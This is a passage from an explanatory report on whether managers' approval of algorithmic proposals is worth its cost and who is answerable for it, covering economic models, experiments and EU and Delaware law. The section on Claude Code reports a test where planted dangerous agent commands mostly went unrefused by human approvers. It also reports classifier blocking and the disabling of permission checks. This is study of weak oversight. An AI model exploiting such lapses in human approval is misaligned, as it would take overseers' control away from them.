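Review can still be worth its cost when mistakes are expensive. If a bad proposal costs 1,000 instead of 100, reviewing 1,000 proposals gains 4,010 even at an error rate of 1%. So a firm with a good algorithm should review fewer proposals, choosing those where a mistake would cost the most. If a mistake would cost 1,000 in 100 of its 1,000 proposals and 100 in the rest, reviewing all of them loses 850, while reviewing only the 100 gains 401.

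A larger order doesn't necessarily make review more worthwhile, though, because a mistaken override may also do more damage. If L and M both rise tenfold, review at an error rate of 1% loses 4,900 per 1,000 proposals. The reviewer is most useful where a bad proposal does far more harm than a mistaken override. For example, money paid to a fraudulent supplier may be unrecoverable, while delaying a genuine payment by a day usually costs little.

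This also assumes a rather good reviewer. The car-parts managers in the previous section, by contrast, changed about half of the bad proposals and almost half of the good ones. When a fifth of proposals are bad, overrides like theirs are worthwhile only if a bad proposal costs nearly four times as much as a wrongful override, before counting the managers' time.

### What the model leaves out

The formula uses averages, so it handles rare disasters badly. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 would cost the firm 50 million. That adds 500 to the average loss per proposal, which far outweighs everything else in the example. But the firm can't estimate this risk from its own records, since 3,000 proposals without a disaster are still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. It also doesn't know whether the reviewer would catch the disastrous proposal. The risk of disaster is therefore a reason to have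 some safeguard, but the best one may be an automatic limit, of the kind Knight Capital lacked, rather than human approval.

Review also shows a firm how often its algorithm is wrong, and overrides can show engineers what the software is missing. The firm can keep most of this benefit at a lower cost by checking a random sample. In the case above where review costs more than it saves, reviewing 50 proposals out of 1,000 would cost about 70 instead of 1,390. The law may also require a person's approval, whether or not it saves money.

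The cost of a review is also easy to underestimate, because it includes whatever else the reviewer could have done with her time. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that headquarters should require a higher expected return from projects it controls itself than from those it delegates, because ordinary profit figures leave out senior managers' attention.

The most serious omission is the reviewer's effort. The model treats d as a fixed number, but it depends on how hard the reviewer chooses to look. Economists have modelled how that choice depends on who has the final say.

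### How checking can discourage work

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate look for a good project. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. They may prefer different projects, though each gets some benefit from the other's favourite. When the boss has the right to decide, she picks her own favourite if she knows what the projects are worth, and approves the subordinate's proposal if only he knows. His pay doesn't depend on the result, so he works only for the chance of getting his own project.

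Suppose her favourite is worth 100 to her and his is worth 80. Suppose also that his chance of finding the answer is 100% if she never investigates, and falls by one percentage point for each point hers rises, because his work then matters less often. If she never investigates, she gets 80. If she finds the answer half the time, she gets 100 in half of all cases and 80 in another quarter, which averages 70 even before counting her effort. Investigating clearly benefits her only when she nearly always finds the answer, as when a 90% chance gives her about 91.

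Half-hearted supervision can therefore be worse than none. But if the boss gives up the right to overrule her subordinate, she has to accept his choices. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she should keep the right to decide on matters she already knows very well, such as activities in which the firm has long experience, because his initiative then adds little.

They also describe a compromise called *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate goes ahead without asking but the boss can stop him later at some cost. If stopping a project costs 50, the boss will tolerate a mistake that costs 20 but not one that costs 200. This gives the subordinate more reason to work than requiring approval first, and gives the boss more control than full delegation.

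Approval in advance is worth most when a decision is hard to reverse, and this is just as true when an algorithm makes the proposal. A supermarket can cancel an olive oil order cheaply until the lorry leaves, so someone can check the order after it is placed. Zillow's contracts to buy homes were hard to escape once signed, which made approval beforehand more valuable.

### Why a firm might choose a weaker AI

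The discouraged subordinate may also be a person who works alongside an algorithm. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give the final decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but the person can learn useful things about the options if she is willing to make the effort.

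When the firm wants that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the person. More surprisingly, it also invests less in making the AI reliable and may adopt a biased one.

An invented example shows how a firm can get better decisions from a weaker AI. Suppose an employee can investigate a decision at a personal cost of 5, and that investigating corrects three-quarters of the AI's mistakes. Each correction is worth 40 to her, in bonuses or pride. If the AI is right 80% of the time, investigating brings her 6 on average (0.2 × 0.75 × 40), so she does it, and 95% of the decisions turn out right. If the firm buys a better AI that is right 90% of the time, investigating brings her only 3, so she stops, and 90% of the decisions turn out right. If she won't investigate a new AI's decisions, the firm should keep the weaker AI unless the new one is right more than 95% of the time.

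Authority works in the same way. If the firm followed her corrections only half the time, investigating would bring her 3 even with the weaker AI, and she would stop investigating. A biased AI may similarly help, because she has more to gain from investigating if she dislikes what will happen otherwise.

I find the result more convincing as a warning than as advice. In the example, the firm could also buy the better AI and raise the value of a correction from 40 to 70. She would then investigate again, and 97.5% of the decisions would be right. Making the AI worse on purpose makes sense only if the firm can't reward careful work directly, perhaps because it can't tell a careful approval from a careless one. Athey similarly says in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. The article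 describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

The theory also assumes that the firm wants the person's effort. If she has little to discover, the firm can buy the best AI available and let it decide.

### Fear of blame

A reviewer can also study a proposal carefully, correctly conclude that it is bad, and still approve it because overruling the machine feels dangerous. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option after seeing a recommendation. She wants what her employer wants, except that a mistake hurts her more if she made it against the machine's advice. She may fear an audit, or she may feel such losses more strongly.

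Suppose a bank loses 10 in profit when its loan officer refuses someone who would have repaid, and 90 when she lends to someone who defaults. She should lend if the probability of default is at most 10%, since 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.1. Now suppose the software recommends refusal, and she expects to be blamed if she lends anyway and the borrower defaults. If that blame feels like a further loss of 100, her threshold falls to 10 / (10 + 90 + 100), or 5%. She then refuses an applicant whose risk she puts at 7% after considering the software's recommendation, although the loan would earn the bank 3 on average.

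Such fear is often stronger for one kind of mistake than another. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who hires a bad candidate against an algorithm's advice may have to explain herself, whereas nobody sees how well a rejected candidate would have done.

They prove that the fear of overruling the machine makes people follow its recommendations more often and makes decisions worse, and that in some cases the firm would do better with no recommendation. The damage tends to be greatest when the decision is hard, because a person who is certain of the answer has nothing to fear from overruling the machine.

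One of their examples allows a rough calculation. A person and a machine each see one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the risky option fails if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The table assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and that a fearful person never chooses the risky option when the machine recommends the safe one.

| What the machine tells the person | Wrong decisions |
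|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| "Safe" or "risky", and she has no fear of blame | 12.5% |
| "Safe" or "risky", and she is fearful | 18.75% |
| The same, but "safe" in a third of cases instead of half | 16.7% |
| "Safe" in a fifth of cases, "risky" or no recommendation in two-fifths each | 10% |

Fear removes half the benefit of the machine's advice. The designer can recover some of it by having the machine give the intimidating recommendation less often, and much more by also having it give no recommendation in unclear cases. Part of that gain would exist even without fear, because silence acts as a third possible message and so adds information. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that when the machine gives a detailed risk score, withholding the middling scores can improve decisions even though it only removes information.

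A firm could apply this by leaving some order lines blank, so that the buyer fills in a quantity without overruling anyone. It could also reduce the fear by investigating failures that followed an approval as thoroughly as those that followed an override. In the review formula, fear lowers both d and f, because a frightened reviewer overturns fewer proposals, good or bad. If d fell from 60% to 30% and f from 5% to 1%, the gain at an error rate of 5% would shrink from 1,050 to 310.

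### Mixing the AI's proposal with a fallback

So far the reviewer has had to accept a proposal or change it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, suggests giving the AI a share of the decision instead:

action = w × AI's proposal + (1 − w) × fallback.

The fallback is a recommendation from a method the firm has already validated, such as its old ordering formula. If the AI proposes 1,000 units, the fallback is 600 and the weight on the AI's proposal, w, is 25%, the firm orders 700. The weight falls when the evidence about current conditions is unclear or changing fast, or when a mistake would be expensive. It doesn't rise just because the AI reports more confidence. People choose the fallback and how cautious the rule is, but don't have to approve each action.

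Dixon tested the idea on simulated investments. These are the average annual growth rates over 500 runs:

| Quality of the AI | Fallback alone | AI alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The mixture prevents most of the damage from a bad AI but gives up about two-thirds of the gain from a perfect one.

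The results were less encouraging with historical market data. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the rule raised the AI's average weight from 26% to 76%, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing whether the rule shifts authority sensibly, not whether it makes money, but a firm would care about both. The rule also beat simpler ones mainly on a scoring system that Dixon designed, which penalises reliance on the AI when risk is high. On the Sharpe ratio alone, its average rank in the simulations matched that of a simple rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

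Mixing also requires the values between two acceptable actions to be acceptable, which is true of order quantities and portfolio weights. But a firm can't buy half a competitor, and splitting an order between two suppliers may lose both volume discounts.

### Designing for the cases people hand over

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who decides whether to use the machine before seeing what it would do. She recognises the kind of situation she is in and either makes the decision herself or hands it to the machine without reviewing the result. This saves the work of checking each proposal, but it changes what makes an algorithm good.

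In one worked example, a person can distinguish four situations and a machine can distinguish four others, giving 16 equally likely combinations. Each combination has a correct answer between 0 and 40. In one of the person's situations the answer is always 40, so she needs no help there. A machine designed to do as well as possible across all 16 cases gives the pair an average squared error of 54.5. Leaving out the four cases she can handle alone and designing the machine for the other 12 reduces the pair's error to 5.3.

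If the second machine decided all 16 cases alone, its average squared error would be about 268, compared with 202 for the first. A firm that chose its software by testing it without people would therefore wrongly buy the first machine.

Finding the best design is harder than the example suggests, because changing the machine also changes which cases people hand over. Greenwood and colleagues prove that no fast method can solve the problem in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. One shortcut is to see which cases people hand over, redesign the machine for those, and repeat. This can settle on a design that isn't the best, but it often did quite well in simulations.

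The model assumes that people know, perhaps from experience, where the machine does better than they do. If the person in the example handed over the situation she should have kept, the specialised machine's average squared error there would be about 1,049, compared with 590 for the general machine. The error would be just as large if the firm removed her to save money without changing the software.

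## What happens to managers' judgement and authority when they mostly approve?

Managers who mostly approve keep the right to overrule the software, but they often lack the time or attention to do so. In one large test, people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous requests from an AI agent. There is much less evidence on whether managers also lose the ability to judge for themselves. Some of their authority passes to whoever chooses the software's goals, limits and default settings.

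### Fourteen seconds per proposal

If 2,000 proposals arrive in an eight-hour day, a manager who takes no breaks has 14.4 seconds for each. If 20 of them each deserve ten minutes' thought, those 20 take three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves about eight and a half seconds for each of the other 1,980. She also has to find the 20, and a quick look may not be enough to show which proposals need more thought.

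According to the public policy professor Ben Green, people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and little time, and they may not be good at judging whether to ban an account anyway (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A firm can solve the time problem by hiring more reviewers, but that would not fix poor judgement.

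### Do people stop paying attention when the AI is good?

The previous section described a theory in which a better AI gives people less reason to check its work. Dell'Acqua tested a version of this theory in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In his model, a person who makes the effort to investigate always finds the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless AI, because the person always investigates, and also with a perfect AI, but any AI in between leaves some mistakes.

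For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI or one of three AIs, and told them how accurate theirs was. They practised on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. These are the results for the other 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

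| Help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect AI | almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application when they had the weaker AI. There is little evidence that this made them more accurate than recruiters with the better AI, because the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, they scored 7.4 against 7.2, a borderline difference (p = 0.06). "Asleep" is a slightly misleading description of the recruiters with the better AI, because they spent about as long on each application as those with no AI.

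The recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its answers. Instead, they overruled it on about a quarter of applications and were right 74% of the time. These figures imply that, out of 100 applications, they corrected about eight of the AI's 15 mistakes but overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. The counts are rough, since the same calculation for the weaker AI gives the implausible result that recruiters caught almost all of its mistakes. The gap between 85% and 74% doesn't depend on these estimates.

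A firm with these results should let the better AI decide alone rather than buy the weaker one to keep recruiters attentive. The model omits this option because it assumes that people who make the effort are always right, but recruiters working without AI were wrong on 28% of applications. The answer could differ for a manager with private information, which the recruiters had little chance to get from a short application.

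### How people approve an AI agent's requests

Some of the best data on approval habits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. It can ask the user for permission before running a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't show that users are careless.

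Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the software, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. A manager who spends 14 seconds on each proposal would reach the fiftieth in about 12 minutes.

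The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects, where a bad command could have deleted their files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was promoting "auto mode", in which a program checks each command and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The program blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more. The 89% is hard to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how often the program blocked safe commands in this test, and a program that blocked every command would also block all the dangerous ones.

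Many users no longer review an AI agent's commands one at a time, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

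Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a move from approval to management by exception. But people who never trusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the figures don't prove that individual users changed their habits.

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is probably partly because a session contains far fewer plans than commands, and partly because users know what they want the program to do, even if they can't tell what a particular command will do. This fits with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions. According to a language model that read the transcripts, people made about 70% of the decisions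 about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

A retailer could apply the same idea by asking a purchasing manager to approve next month's budget for each category and a list of promotions, instead of 2,000 order lines. She is more likely to know something useful about a promotion than about an individual order line. But she would no longer see an order with an extra zero, so the firm would need an automatic limit on order size to catch it.

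### Requiring a person to check

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms that officials use. Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the required oversight. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause (see the next section).

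Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public then reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

A firm could test its reviewers before relying on them. Suppose it secretly adds 100 bad proposals to the normal flow over a few weeks, and makes sure that none can take effect. If the reviewers catch only 14, the check is weak, even allowing for a margin of error of about seven either way. The firm could then give them fewer proposals or better information and run the test again.

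### Losing the ability to judge unaided

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but she may find it harder to regain a skill she hasn't used for five years. A new employee who has only ever approved proposals may never have learned that skill.

The recruiting experiment does not show that AI made recruiters less skilled, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of skill loss. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI became less skilled in their own judgement and made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI did about two percentage points better than those without AI, a difference that could be chance. Dell'Acqua also never took the AI away to test their judgement without it, and one hour would be a very short time in which to lose a skill.

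Dell'Acqua instead cites Matthew Beane's (2019) research on robotic surgery to support the idea that delegation can erode skill. Medicine is a good place to look for this effect because hospitals can compare the results of the same procedure before and after they introduce a machine. It is less clear how far such findings apply to managers. A surgeon's skill is partly manual and needs practice, while much of a buyer's usefulness comes from knowing suppliers and competitors, and she can keep that knowledge up to date while software does the calculations. But a buyer who approves a proposal seldom finds out whether her own figure would have been better, so she could become worse at forecasting without noticing.

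The second Anthropic study gives some idea of what firms could lose if fewer people learned a subject properly. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The transcript confirmed success, for example through a passed test, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. But since a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, it may have rated some users as experts because their sessions went well.

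If the software is better than any buyer and rarely fails, a firm may not need buyers who can do the calculation themselves, just as it doesn't need clerks who can do long division. But losing that skill matters if the firm relies on its buyers to spot bad proposals. In the previous section's example, a reviewer who caught 60% of bad proposals gained the firm 1,050 per 1,000 proposals when 5% were bad. If her skill declines and she catches only 40%, the gain falls to 50.

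A firm could measure how much a manager's judgement declines by hiding the software's proposal on a random selection of lines and asking her for her own figure. Suppose she now gets 70% of them roughly right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, the firm would need to test her on about 360 lines now and another 360 later. At a minute per line, each round would take six hours. The test would also give her some practice, which may be more useful than the measurement. The method wouldn't work for decisions about mergers or new markets, because managers make too few of them.

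### An algorithm that didn't fit the organisation chart

So far, the manager has had the same job, with software added. But the software may work best on a set of decisions that doesn't match anyone's job. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* (2023) describes this at a large online clothing retailer, which it calls AlgoCo. One of the researchers worked there unpaid for ten months and returned for a month a year later.

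AlgoCo's merchandising department, which had around 200 people, divided up its work so that each person had a manageable number of decisions. If it needed 500,000 items for a quarter, planning managers might assign 100,000 to each of five teams, and 20,000 to each of the five buyers in the men's team. The buyer for men's denim then chose the styles and quantities, while planners used spreadsheets to work out how her choices would affect revenue, margins and the *keep rate*, the share of customers sent an item who bought it.

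During the study, the company's data scientists built an algorithm that proposed a complete plan for each buyer. The buyer chose what to maximise, such as the keep rate, and added her own conditions, such as requiring 10% of items to be red. Calculations that had taken weeks now took seconds. Buyers and data scientists then noticed that the algorithm predicted better results when it planned for a whole team at once.

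An invented example shows why. A dress buyer and a jeans buyer can each order two styles. The table gives the algorithm's predicted profit for each style, in thousands of dollars.

| | Best style | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Jeans | 38 | 20 | 15 |

If the algorithm plans for each buyer separately, it picks two styles of dress and two of jeans and predicts a profit of 153. If it plans for both together, it picks three styles of dress and one of jeans and predicts 173. The jeans buyer loses half of her order. Only the buyers' manager has the right to approve the joint plan, and she probably knows less about jeans than the jeans buyer does. Pooling decisions therefore moves formal authority up to someone with less private information and more reason to rubber-stamp.

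The better results at AlgoCo were also only predictions. An algorithm with fewer restrictions will always predict a result at least as good, because it could still choose the old plan. It will also tend to pick styles whose sales it has overestimated. If the third dress is really worth 15, the joint plan earns 148, less than the separate plans. To find out whether pooling raises sales, AlgoCo would have to try it in some teams and compare actual sales.

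The gain is still plausible, because the old division caused some problems. For example, menswear and womenswear buyers could both miss androgynous styles. The vice president of buying said that buyers chose for the average customer and poorly served people with unusual ages, tastes or budgets.

One team, which bought plus-size clothes, agreed to try planning as a group. Its buyers would no longer have individual targets, and their roles might change every season. A year later, the department had still not reorganised. The researchers expect that such a change could take many more years.

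### Who gains authority?

The data scientists at AlgoCo gained little formal authority, though they were the obvious candidates to gain it. Before the new algorithm existed, they had argued for dividing the women's department by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other customer attribute. The buyers' side preferred to divide it by price and won, because it was their department. The data scientists also let buyers impose any condition they liked on the new algorithm.

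They did gain influence in another way. A buyer who wanted 10% of her clothes to be red could now see how much that condition lowered the predicted result. She could previously rely on her taste, but now she may feel she has to justify it against a prediction that is based on past sales and may miss a new fashion for red. The planning managers were in a similar position, having divided up the buying for over a decade without anyone asking whether a different division would sell more clothes.

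Software suppliers gain authority through default settings. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. A program then checked the commands that users had previously approved themselves, unless they switched back or had already set their own default. A customer's administrators can also choose the setting for the whole organisation, as the health company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. Such a change can remove one kind of approval from hundreds of people's work without changing their formal roles.

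Top managers can gain too, if they control the settings. Pinsonneault and Kraemer argued that the effects of earlier computers were mixed because they depended on who already held the decision rights, and this explanation fits AlgoCo well. The buyers controlled their department, so they kept its structure and got a tool that followed their instructions. If head office had owned both the software and the budget, the same algorithm could have reduced the buyers to approving its plans.

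Authority also depends on how easily each group can change the settings. If a buyer needs permission from three departments to change a limit, but the data team can change it at any time, the data team has more authority over her orders than the organisation chart suggests.

### Better work or an empty role?

The optimistic view is that software takes over the tedious part of a manager's job and leaves her the interesting part. AlgoCo's buyers, for example, no longer spent weeks on calculations but still chose among the plans, negotiated with suppliers and secured the goods. They put up little resistance to the algorithm, perhaps because they had helped to design it and kept control of their decisions.

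The planners' experience was more mixed. The algorithm automated many of their calculations, and by the end of the study buyers were making plans in meetings that no planner attended. Planners were less involved in deciding what the company would buy, yet they told the researchers that they were busier than ever, partly with technical work on how the company organised its data.

Approving proposals doesn't by itself free managers' time. A manager who gives 14 seconds to each of 2,000 proposals fills her day. If the firm instead sends her only the 200 that most need attention and she takes a minute on each, she finishes in three hours and 20 minutes and has more than half the day left. The optimistic view therefore depends on managers giving up most of their approvals.

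The effect on managers' judgement and authority also depends on what they may do when they aren't approving proposals. A manager who can correct a forecast, change a limit or renegotiate with a supplier can use the time she saves to improve thousands of later proposals. If other departments control all of these, she has more time but no important decisions to make.

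## Who is answerable for a machine's proposal that a person approved?

A firm is usually answerable to outsiders for what it does, whether a person or a machine chose the action. A manager's approval mainly affects who takes the blame inside the firm, and whether the firm has obeyed laws that require a person to take part in certain decisions. Courts have sometimes disregarded an approval that was only a formality, but few cases have been decided.

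### One dismissal

Suppose a retailer's software reads warehouse timecards, finds that a worker has missed 14 shifts, and proposes dismissing her. A personnel manager with 60 such proposals to get through that morning approves it. The worker was on protected medical leave, which is recorded in a personnel file the software doesn't read.

Her claim is normally against the retailer, as her employer. Blaming the machine won't help the retailer. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds on bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

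The retailer's chance of recovering its loss from the software's supplier depends largely on their contract. If the supplier promised that the software would check for protected leave, the retailer has a good case. The worker would find it harder to sue the supplier. The EU's revised product liability directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury and damage to property or data, not the loss of a job. Suppliers can be sued directly in other fields, as RealPage was over rents.

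The data team and the personnel manager owe their duties mainly to the retailer, which can discipline them. If the data team knew that the leave records were missing and told nobody, it is more at fault than the manager, but only her name is on the approval. The directors also owe their duties to the retailer rather than to the worker, and might have to compensate it if it lost a lot of money because they had ignored warnings about the software.

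It is less clear how carefully the retailer has to monitor its software. Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026), in *AI and Strategic Decisions*, argue that the EU's liability proposals focused on manufacturers and didn't settle when a business that uses AI has monitored it negligently. The European Commission has since withdrawn one of those proposals, a directive on AI liability, so the answer depends mostly on each country's general law. Mozzarelli and Schneider also point out that a business can monitor a system only within the limits of the manufacturer's design and instructions. If the screen has no field for protected leave, the manager can't check it there.

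### Why directors have to be human

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Germany requires the same of each member of the management board, which runs a public company while a second board supervises it. Mozzarelli and Schneider note that an AI system can't be a director in the EU because it lacks legal personality, which includes the capacity to owe duties and be sued.

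The rule would make sense even if software made excellent decisions. A company has to be able to claim damages from a director who breaks her duties, and a court may ban her from serving again. Neither penalty would work on an algorithm, because it has no money or career.

Human directors can still delegate a great deal. A Delaware board may leave daily business to executives, who may leave much of it to software, but the board itself has to approve a merger. A German management board can have others prepare and carry out its decisions, but it can't delegate its responsibility for leading the company. In either place, a board could let software order olive oil without seeing the orders, but it couldn't resolve to merge with whichever rival a model picks.

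Directors also have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had met for about two hours, relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and hadn't read the agreement. A board that relied in the same way on a model's one-page summary would be in a similar position.

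Directors must keep watch after they delegate. Under Delaware's *Caremark* decision (1996), they must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. Shareholders seldom win such claims, because they have to show something close to a deliberate failure. German directors face a greater risk. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because he had not ensured that it had an effective system for preventing bribery.

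An EU regulation known as DORA makes this duty explicit for technology at banks and other financial firms. Mozzarelli and Schneider explain that it gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for the risks of the firm's computer systems. Directors therefore can't treat a failure like Knight Capital's as a matter for the technicians.

### Is relying on an algorithm protected?

Both systems have a *business judgement rule*, which protects directors who made an informed and honest decision that turned out badly. The protection is stronger in Delaware.

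| | Delaware | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their case? | Usually the shareholder who sues | The director |
| How careless must a director be to break her duty? | Grossly negligent | Negligent |
| Can the company exempt directors from damages for carelessness in advance? | Yes, in its charter | No |

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on employees' reports, and on experts chosen with reasonable care. An algorithm may not count as an expert, since the statute refers to a "person". This may matter little in practice, because an employee will usually present the model's results, and the dispute will then be about whether the directors had good reason to trust those results.

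Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a stricter test in 2011 for directors who rely on legal advice. They must choose an independent and qualified adviser, give that adviser all the facts, and check that the advice is plausible. It is uncertain how far this test applies to algorithms, but it would be sensible for them too. Under it, a supplier's assurance that its model works would not count as independent.

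Suppose a model values a takeover target at $500 million because it assumes that a patent will last ten years, but the patent expires in two. A director can't rebuild the model, but she can ask which assumptions matter most and have somebody check them. If she did, and the patent office's records were wrong, she should be protected from liability. If she only read the recommendation, a German court would expect her to show why she thought that was enough. In Delaware, the shareholders would have to prove gross negligence, and the company's charter might still exempt her from paying damages.

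If a model eventually becomes known to value companies better than bankers do, a board that refuses to look at its estimate may have trouble showing that it met its duty to be informed.

### The dispute over strategic decisions

Scholars disagree about how much of a board's work software should do. Mozzarelli and Schneider describe enthusiasts who believe that software could reduce conflicts of interest, since an algorithm receives no bonus, and might make independent directors unnecessary. Some would accept "robo-directors". Sceptics reply that the conflicts would move into the code, because a chief executive who chooses the model and its goals could favour herself, and shareholders might find this harder to notice.

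Mozzarelli and Schneider think both groups treat corporate decisions as too similar. Some decisions, such as those in high-frequency trading or checks for money laundering, follow a protocol that people have already agreed on. Software can make these almost alone, while a person monitors the results. A merger or the choice of a new board member has no such protocol. People can frame the question in many ways, which may lead to different answers, and they have to weigh conflicting interests. Mozzarelli and Schneider conclude that algorithms can help with these decisions but shouldn't make them alone, and that adding a human monitor is not enough because the monitor may be overloaded. They prefer rules and designs that improve how the person and the machine work together.

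This is more convincing than either extreme, but the line is hard to draw. Each home Zillow bought was a fairly routine purchase, yet together the purchases put the whole business at risk. High-frequency trading, one of the paper's examples of a routine decision, can go wrong as fast as Knight's order system did. A board should therefore also ask how much the company could lose if a routine decision went wrong thousands of times before anyone stopped it.

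### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers a refused loan or a dismissal, but not an order for olive oil. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

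In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court made it riskier for a firm to try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having somebody click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

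The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU's judges also worried that if only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. They treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, but left the German court to decide whether national law allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

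So a proposal can legally count as the decision when the people who receive it nearly always follow it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The judgment sets no percentage, and a firm's overall adherence would be the wrong figure. Suppose a bank's software proposes 900 acceptances and 100 refusals, and loan officers follow all the acceptances but only 60 of the refusals. Adherence is 96%, yet the officers overturn 40% of the proposals that would hurt an applicant.

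The judgment concerned a score that passed from one company to another. The retailer in the dismissal example runs the software itself, so a court could more easily require it to explain the result, and might not treat the software's proposal as a separate decision. The retailer would still have to show that its manager's approval was real. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The personnel manager would probably not meet the last requirement, since she never opened the file.

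The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

The article may change. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, the European Commission proposed amending the article as part of a wider reform, but an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped that change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks had to wait until the European Parliament settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

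### Article 14 of the AI Act

Unlike Article 22, which restricts decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about design. It requires manufacturers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

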